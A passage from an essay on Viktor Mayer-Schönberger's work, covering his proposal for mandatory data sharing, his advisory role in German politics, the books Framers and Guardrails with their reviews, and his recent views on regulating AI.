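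In his chapter on the feedback effect, he answers that much data comes from machines and is not about people, and that new methods can protect the rest. He mentions fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. But a rival would then have to work with encrypted records rather than the unencrypted samples he describes elsewhere. He was more cautious with MIT Technology Review, conceding that the mandate does not solve privacy problems. He said it might help indirectly, because search engines that respect privacy have given poor results for lack of training data.

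The other objection is that companies will collect less data if they have to share it. The OECD's *Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data* advises governments to consider the detrimental effects of mandatory access. Mayer-Schönberger replies that a company keeps all its data and gives rivals only a random part, so it still profits from collecting data. This is convincing for clicks and searches, which accumulate anyway as people use a service, but less so for data that cost a lot to gather, such as the street images and road measurements from Google's Street View cars. A rival that received those for free would have less reason to send out its own cars.

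### Access Rules and the IMF article

In *Access Rules*, Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge extend their argument from online marketplaces to data access in general, and show that duties to share are not new. Mayer-Schönberger (2025) lists precedents in "Why Data Should Be Shared", published in the December issue of *Finance & Development*, the International Monetary Fund's magazine. The American military lets everyone use the signals of its GPS satellites, which made a large industry possible. Companies must publish their financial results and emissions, and inventors get a patent only if they disclose how the invention works. In the 1950s an antitrust settlement required AT&T to let American firms use its transistor patents for free, which he credits with "essentially bootstrapping Silicon Valley".

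These precedents support the general principle more than they support the mandate itself. A state can give away its own satellite signal without affecting a competitor, and a patent describes an invention, not customers' behaviour. AT&T had also sold transistor licences since 1952, before the settlement, so not all of the benefit came from the settlement. A closer case is Google's purchase of the airline software company ITA in 2011, when the US Justice Department made Google keep ITA's travel data available to competitors. He also points to the recent antitrust trial in which Google had to give competitors access to some of its data.

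The rest of the article applies the feedback effect to AI. He writes that six companies account for almost half of internet traffic, and that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon dominate computing capacity for AI. He rejects giving people more control over their data, because each person would have to spend time on it for little personal benefit. He also rejects ownership of data, because small firms would struggle to negotiate all the licences. Access duties avoid such negotiations and push companies to use the data they have. He says that at least 80 percent of the data that companies collect worldwide is never used. In his earlier chapter, he gave a similar figure, "up to 85 percent", for data that companies underuse. That figure came from Veritas, which sells data management software.

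He now recommends mandates "especially" for nonpersonal data. That would avoid much of the privacy problem, but the searches, clicks and purchases behind the feedback effect all begin as personal data.

### Advising governments

The proposal brought him into German politics, after his earlier work for the Austrian finance minister. On 22 August 2018 the German cabinet set up a Digital Council (Digitalrat), according to *SPD begrüßt die Einsetzung des Digitalrates* (2018), a press release by the Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion). He was one of the council's ten members, and its chair, the former defence official Katrin Suder, asked him to lead its work on data. The council advised Chancellor Angela Merkel and her ministers in confidence, so outsiders can't trace what he contributed.

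The council no longer exists. The Bundesregierung (2021), Germany's federal government, said in a May 2021 podcast that the council's work would end that autumn with the parliamentary term. His University of Oxford profile still lists his membership as current. According to the same profile, his work on data access, "as detailed in 'Access Rules'", "directly led to policy changes in Europe".

The dates show that the claim, if true, applies to the idea and not to that book. Oxford set out its evidence in *Advancing legal rules mandating data sharing to ensure innovation*, a submission to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the British assessment that influences universities' research funding. The submission covers events up to December 2020 and rests on *Big Data*, *Reinventing Capitalism* and articles from 2015 and 2018. *Access Rules* came out in 2022, and its German version, *Machtmaschinen*,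 appeared only in 2020.

The evidence is best for the Social Democratic Party (SPD), then the junior partner in Merkel's coalition. The SPD's head of media policy wrote in a letter for Oxford's submission that Mayer-Schönberger's ideas had "influenced and helped us better conceptualize our position". At the party's request, he and the competition economist Justus Haucap delivered a paper on a "data for all" law in December 2018. Two months later, *Digitaler Fortschritt durch ein Daten-für-Alle-Gesetz*, by the party's leader, Andrea Nahles, proposed such a law. It does not mention Mayer-Schönberger but uses his terms, including "superstar firms" and the trio of network, scale and feedback effects.

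Oxford's chronology is less reliable. It says that Nahles sought his advice in autumn 2018 and changed her position as a result, but the evidence it cites is a newspaper article she published on 13 August. By then, as Xinhua Silk Road reported, she already wanted companies above a certain market share to release an anonymous, representative part of their data. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge's *Foreign Affairs* article went online the same day and mentions her support. She had probably taken the idea from their book, available in German from 2017, or they had been in touch earlier than Oxford says.

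The SPD then moved away from Mayer-Schönberger's design. *Daten teilen für digitalen Fortschritt*, the resolution its congress passed in December 2019, calls for a state agency to administer the sharing, whereas he wanted firms to deal with each other directly. It also aims to give competitors as nearly as possible the same quantity of data as the dominant firm, far more than 3 to 5 percent. The duty to share would apply on "data-driven markets", a term also used in the title of Prüfer's *Competition Policy and Data Sharing on Data-driven Markets*, a paper for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the foundation close to the SPD. The resolution may have drawn as much on Prüfer's work as on Mayer-Schönberger's.

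Germany adopted a narrower rule. Under the competition act as amended in January 2021, a dominant company that refuses access to its data may be abusing its position, but only under certain conditions, which authorities or courts must examine case by case. In its data strategy of the same month, the government promised only to evaluate whether sharing should become compulsory in some markets.

Oxford has no comparable witness to his influence on the European Union. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Unlocking innovation through data access* states that his work contributed to the Digital Markets Act of 2022, but cites no document. The earlier submission relies on similarities between his proposal and the Commission's texts, and its list of evidence includes no letter from a Commission official. The one real similarity is that the act obliges Google to offer rival search engines anonymised data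 on rankings, queries, clicks and views. But the rivals have to pay a fair price, the amount of data they receive does not rise with Google's market share, and the rule covers only search, the market for which Prüfer and a colleague had proposed data sharing in 2012.

The EU's Data Act of 2023 would fit the dates of *Access Rules* better, but neither of Oxford's accounts mentions it. The Act gives people and companies that use connected products, such as cars or factory machines, a right to the data these generate and lets them pass the data on to another firm. The data is shared only when a user asks. Mayer-Schönberger had criticised the same weakness in data portability, the existing right to take one's personal data to another company.

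## Framers and Guardrails: two books on human decisions and AI

While he was making the case for data sharing, Mayer-Schönberger also wrote two books about how people decide and how far computers should decide for them. *Framers* (2021), which he wrote with Kenneth Cukier and Francis de Véricourt, is about what goes on in people's heads before they decide. De Véricourt is a professor of management science at ESMT, a business school in Berlin, where he directs the Center for Decisions, Models and Data. *Guardrails* (2024), which Mayer-Schönberger wrote with Urs Gasser, is about the outside rules and pressures that act on people when they decide. Gasser is a professor at the Technical University of Munich and heads its school for social sciences and technology. He previously worked at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and wrote *Born Digital*, about growing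 up with digital technology, with John Palfrey.

### How framing works

*Framers* (Cukier, Mayer-Schönberger and de Véricourt, 2021) defines a frame as a mental model that someone chooses and applies to a situation. It picks out some features of the world and leaves out the rest. An industrialist looks at a rainforest and sees timber, while an environmentalist sees the "lungs of the planet". The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had used "framing effect" for a flaw in reasoning that leads people to choose differently when the same outcomes are worded differently. In *Framers*, framing is a deliberate skill that people use to work out their options before they choose.

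Mayer-Schönberger gave the investment firm Baillie Gifford (2022) the example of getting home from central London by taxi, Underground, bicycle or on foot. Most advice on decisions is about comparing such options, but he thinks the power lies "not in the comparison but in the generation" of options. In a May 2021 talk that Gasser hosted, the Berkman Klein Center's *Framing Decisions* (2021), he criticised behavioural economists for the same reason, since someone who chooses rationally between two bad options still ends up with a bad one.

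*Framers* opens with the search for a new antibiotic. Drug developers usually look for substances that are structurally similar to drugs that work. This fails with antibiotics, because researchers have already examined most of the similar substances, and bacteria quickly become resistant to a new drug that resembles an old one. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT, and a team under the bioengineer Jim Collins instead looked for substances that killed bacteria, whatever their structure. They trained an algorithm on more than 2,300 compounds to recognise which ones stopped *E. coli* from growing. They then applied it to about 6,000 molecules in the Drug Repurposing Hub, and later to more than 100 million in another database. In early 2020 one molecule stood out, and they named it halicin after HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

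The case contains all three parts of framing. Causal thinking means understanding what produces what, and the team understood that bacteria quickly become resistant to drugs that closely resemble older ones. Counterfactuals are imagined alternatives to reality, here an antibiotic unlike any that doctors already had. Constraints limit the imagination to what someone can actually do. A driver with a flat tyre, for example, thinks about the jack and wrench in the boot, not about antigravity. Barzilay's team searched only databases of known molecules and looked for one measurable effect, so a laboratory could test any molecule the algorithm selected.

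In his talk, Mayer-Schönberger called constraints "perhaps the most important element." He mentioned the architect Frank Gehry, who said that constraints such as gravity make up 85 percent of his work and that he uses the remaining 15 percent freely.

The emphasis on causes is a change for him and Cukier, who had written in *Big Data* that a correlation is often enough to act on. In an interview for the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Framers*, one of the authors used climate change to explain why it sometimes isn't. A series of rising temperatures doesn't prove that people caused the rise. Scientists also need a model of what the temperature would have been without people.

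### When a frame does not fit

People sometimes have to replace a frame, which *Framers* calls reframing. Nokia led the world in mobile phones in 2008. It thought like a telecoms company, so it valued small, cheap and reliable handsets. Apple's iPhone was bulkier and more expensive and had more faults, but Apple thought like a computer company and cared about ease of use and new software features. Apple's frame suited customers better.

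The right frame is much easier to identify once the outcome is known. Morgan (2022), in *In the frame?*, a review for *The Psychologist*, describes a "roll call" of innovators, from Descartes and Einstein to Jeff Bezos and the founder of IKEA, whom the book redefines as framers. A list of successes can't show how often bold reframing fails, though Mayer-Schönberger conceded in his talk that it is risky.

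The book's account of Trofim Lysenko, Stalin's favoured agronomist, illustrates the problem. Lysenko held that farmers could plant crops close together because members of the same class don't compete for resources. The crops died or rotted, and the policy contributed to famines that killed millions. Cukier and colleagues call this a misapplied frame. But Lysenko had applied a frame from one field to another, which they elsewhere recommend as a way of reframing. Soviet scientists lacked the freedom to reject it, since the state dismissed, imprisoned or executed those who questioned his findings.

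*Framers* therefore gives its best answer in the chapter on pluralism, which argues that societies should keep many frames in use at once and reject only a frame that denies the existence of others. Malavika Jayaram, who runs the research organisation Digital Asia Hub, welcomed this rule in the discussion after the talk but raised a question about power. She said people in poorer countries always have to ask whether a frame is their own or one that somebody else, such as a development bank, has imposed.

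### What computers could not do, according to Framers

The authors offer framing as an alternative to two attitudes they reject. "Hyperrationalists" want to leave decisions to data and algorithms, while "emotionalists" trust their gut. Against the hyperrationalists, they wrote in 2021 that "computers and algorithms cannot frame".

The authors credit the discovery of halicin, which newspapers had attributed to AI, to the people who defined the problem, chose the molecules for training and later worked out why the drug killed bacteria. They make the same argument about AlphaZero, a game-playing system that Google DeepMind unveiled in 2018. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, then beat the best existing chess program. Grandmasters were amazed at how readily it sacrificed pieces to gain mobility. The authors insist that AlphaZero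 had conceived nothing, although its play looked like a new strategy, and that such a system "can neither generalize nor explain". In their view, the people who studied its games turned the moves into ideas that others could use.

These claims date from the year before ChatGPT came out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

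The proof is strong evidence against the broadest version of the 2021 claim. Mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years, so there was no existing proof for Claude to copy. Work of this kind requires coming up with new intermediate statements and asking what would follow if one of them were true or false, which means imagining alternatives under very strict constraints. By Alpöge's account, Claude was far ahead in the last part of the work.

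It does not refute the narrower claim that people pose the questions. Bernhard Riemann posed this one, and Alpöge guided the early work. A mathematical problem also has an exact standard for what counts as a solution, whereas a government in a pandemic first has to decide whether it is mainly protecting health, schools or jobs. A proof is weak evidence of whether an AI could make that decision well.

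But the narrower claim also has a weakness. If the people who set the task deserve the credit for halicin, every AI discovery is a human achievement as long as a person started the work, and no result could count against the theory. A fairer test would be whether an AI can come up with a question that nobody has asked and that experts find worth pursuing.

### What Guardrails means by its title

*Guardrails* (Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger, 2024) uses the word for all the outside influences that limit and direct people's decisions, including social norms, laws and, increasingly, technology. The image comes from the barriers along a motorway. In a blog post also titled "Guardrails", the computer scientist Joanna Bryson stresses that these barriers are not walls, because people can climb over them or even move them. She describes this room for human agency as the core of the book.

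The family doctor Franklin Berkey, who reviewed the book for a medical journal, writes that the authors want societies to govern decisions rather than data. This differs considerably from Mayer-Schönberger's earlier proposals, which set rules for how long people keep information or who may access it.

### Why the authors distrust technical fixes

An algorithm that replaces biased and tired people learns the prejudices in their past decisions. As it makes more of the decisions, later versions learn from its output, and the bias grows. Berkey (2024), in *Guardrails*, retells the book's case of a Black couple with six-figure salaries and very good credit scores who were refused a mortgage. The authors also cite a study in which lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances.

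The mechanism is plausible, but the figure doesn't measure it. The figure matches the result of a 2021 investigation by the news site The Markup, which had no access to applicants' credit scores and couldn't separate the effect of software from that of loan officers.

Misinformation is a different problem because what counts as acceptable depends on context and changes over time. Facebook's algorithms handle this poorly, so the company also employed 15,000 people to moderate content.

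The book's most dramatic case fits its argument less well. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had received conflicting instructions, to climb from the plane's warning system and to descend from the air traffic controller. They obeyed the controller and flew into the other plane, whose crew was descending on the instructions of its own system. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger still conclude that blindly accepting a machine's decision is a mistake, although obeying the warning system would have prevented this collision. The case better supports their general view that people need a shared rule for such conflicts. International aviation rules now direct pilots to follow the warning system.

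### The three design principles

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger propose that good guardrails should strengthen individuals' ability to decide, take account of the social good, and stay flexible when circumstances change. Bryson calls the social requirement legitimacy, meaning that guardrails must be rooted in a society's own institutions. She describes flexibility as learning, in which a society keeps improving its rules.

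A medical example shows what each principle would require. Berkey mentions research in which doctors ordered fewer tests as the day went on. Suppose a tired doctor sees a patient with headaches at six in the evening, and an AI system recommends against a brain scan.

To strengthen the doctor's own judgement, the hospital could have her write down her assessment before the software shows its recommendation. She must also be able to see the reasons for the recommendation and reject it without penalty. Otherwise she will probably just agree with it, in which case her review adds nothing.

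The social good limits her freedom, because scanners are scarce and other patients are waiting. It also means that a medical association or public authority, not the company selling the software, should decide how many missed tumours are acceptable. That body should also check whether the system recommends fewer scans for some groups of patients than for others with the same symptoms.

Flexibility requires the hospital to record what happens and revise its rules, which is difficult. Suppose the system advises against a scan 2,000 times in six months, and doctors overrule it in 200 cases and find ten tumours. The hospital knows something about those 200 patients but nothing about the 1,800 who went home, unless it contacts them later. If the hospital doesn't contact them, the next version of the software, if trained on these records, may treat all 1,800 recommendations as correct, which is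 the same loop as in the mortgage example.

The principles can also conflict. If the follow-up showed that doctors do worse when they overrule the software, respect for their judgement would be a reason to let them keep doing so, and concern for patients a reason to limit it. The principles alone don't settle which should prevail. Berkey ends by reassuring family doctors that their jobs are secure, but this doesn't follow from the book, which is about how people should make decisions, not whom hospitals will employ.

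### Reviews of Guardrails

Bryson reviewed the book in *Science* under the title *Governing society with flexible AI*. She called it "short, fascinating, and readable" and wrote that she had never seen so much clarity about the whole context of governance and its relation to AI. When she agreed to review it in late 2023, she expected it to be at least partly about the filters that companies were adding to chatbots, but it is not. *Science* had no room for her explanation of the difference, so she published it on her blog.

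Bryson adds that the two meanings of "guardrail" are related, since such filters also push a system towards acceptable output without guaranteeing it. She worries that companies, and sometimes governments, increasingly use software to impose limits that nobody can override. A driver can decide to exceed the speed limit on the way to a hospital, unless the car's software prevents it.

Kirkus Reviews called *Guardrails* "a dense, complex read" for academics and warned that anyone hoping for a "one-size-fits-all model of regulation" would be disappointed. The reviewer credits the book with offering a conceptual framework instead, based on cases ranging from European technology law to Wikipedia's rules for contributors.

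Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger have in effect answered that a single model would be a mistake. The Berkman Klein Center's *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation* (2024) introduces their *Foreign Policy* essay, in which they defend experiments with different rules, provided that regulators learn from one another. They concede that this diversity raises costs, but consider the warnings about harm to consumers "a bit self-serving". Their answer is reasonable, but it doesn't help an official who has to draft a rule this year decide which experiment to start with.

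### His views on AI in 2025 and 2026

He and Gasser returned to regulation in February 2026, after the European Commission announced that it would revise the EU's AI Act before all of it applied. Civil society groups feared that the Commission was giving in to American pressure. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), he and Gasser say they are uneasy about how certain both sides are. Nobody yet knows the long-term effects of people consulting AI as they would a doctor or a lawyer. Regulators may be worrying about the wrong things, as they did in the early days of steam trains, when they feared that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and overlooked the danger of exploding boilers.

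They argue that governments shouldn't wait, comparing delay to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. Deciding not to act, they write, also shapes society. They reject the choice between bad rules now and no rules at all, because legislators can change a law once they know more. They therefore want regulators to gather evidence continuously, adjust their rules, and examine how well their own agencies learn.

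Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that this is difficult, since agreement on a law is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability. They offer no mechanism to overcome it, such as a sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a set date unless parliament renews it. Mayer-Schönberger had proposed much the same for computer files in *Delete*.

His position on human agency has hardly changed since *Framers*. "AI looks into the past to help us with the present," he told a Chinese outlet in December 2025, but when the present requires imagination, "only the human mind can do that". In the interview, published as *Oxford Scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger* (Dan, Zhu and Dong, 2025), he gives the moon landing, vaccines and aeroplanes as examples of progress without precedent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also without precedent, came eleven months later.

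In the essay and the interview, he does not discuss existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In *Framers*, he and his co-authors wrote that people's response to threats, including new technologies, could decide between "survival and extinction". But the danger they described from AI was that people would stop using their own judgement, not that a system would escape human control. Leaving out existential risk leaves a gap in his case for revisable rules, because legislators can correct a mistake only if society survives it.
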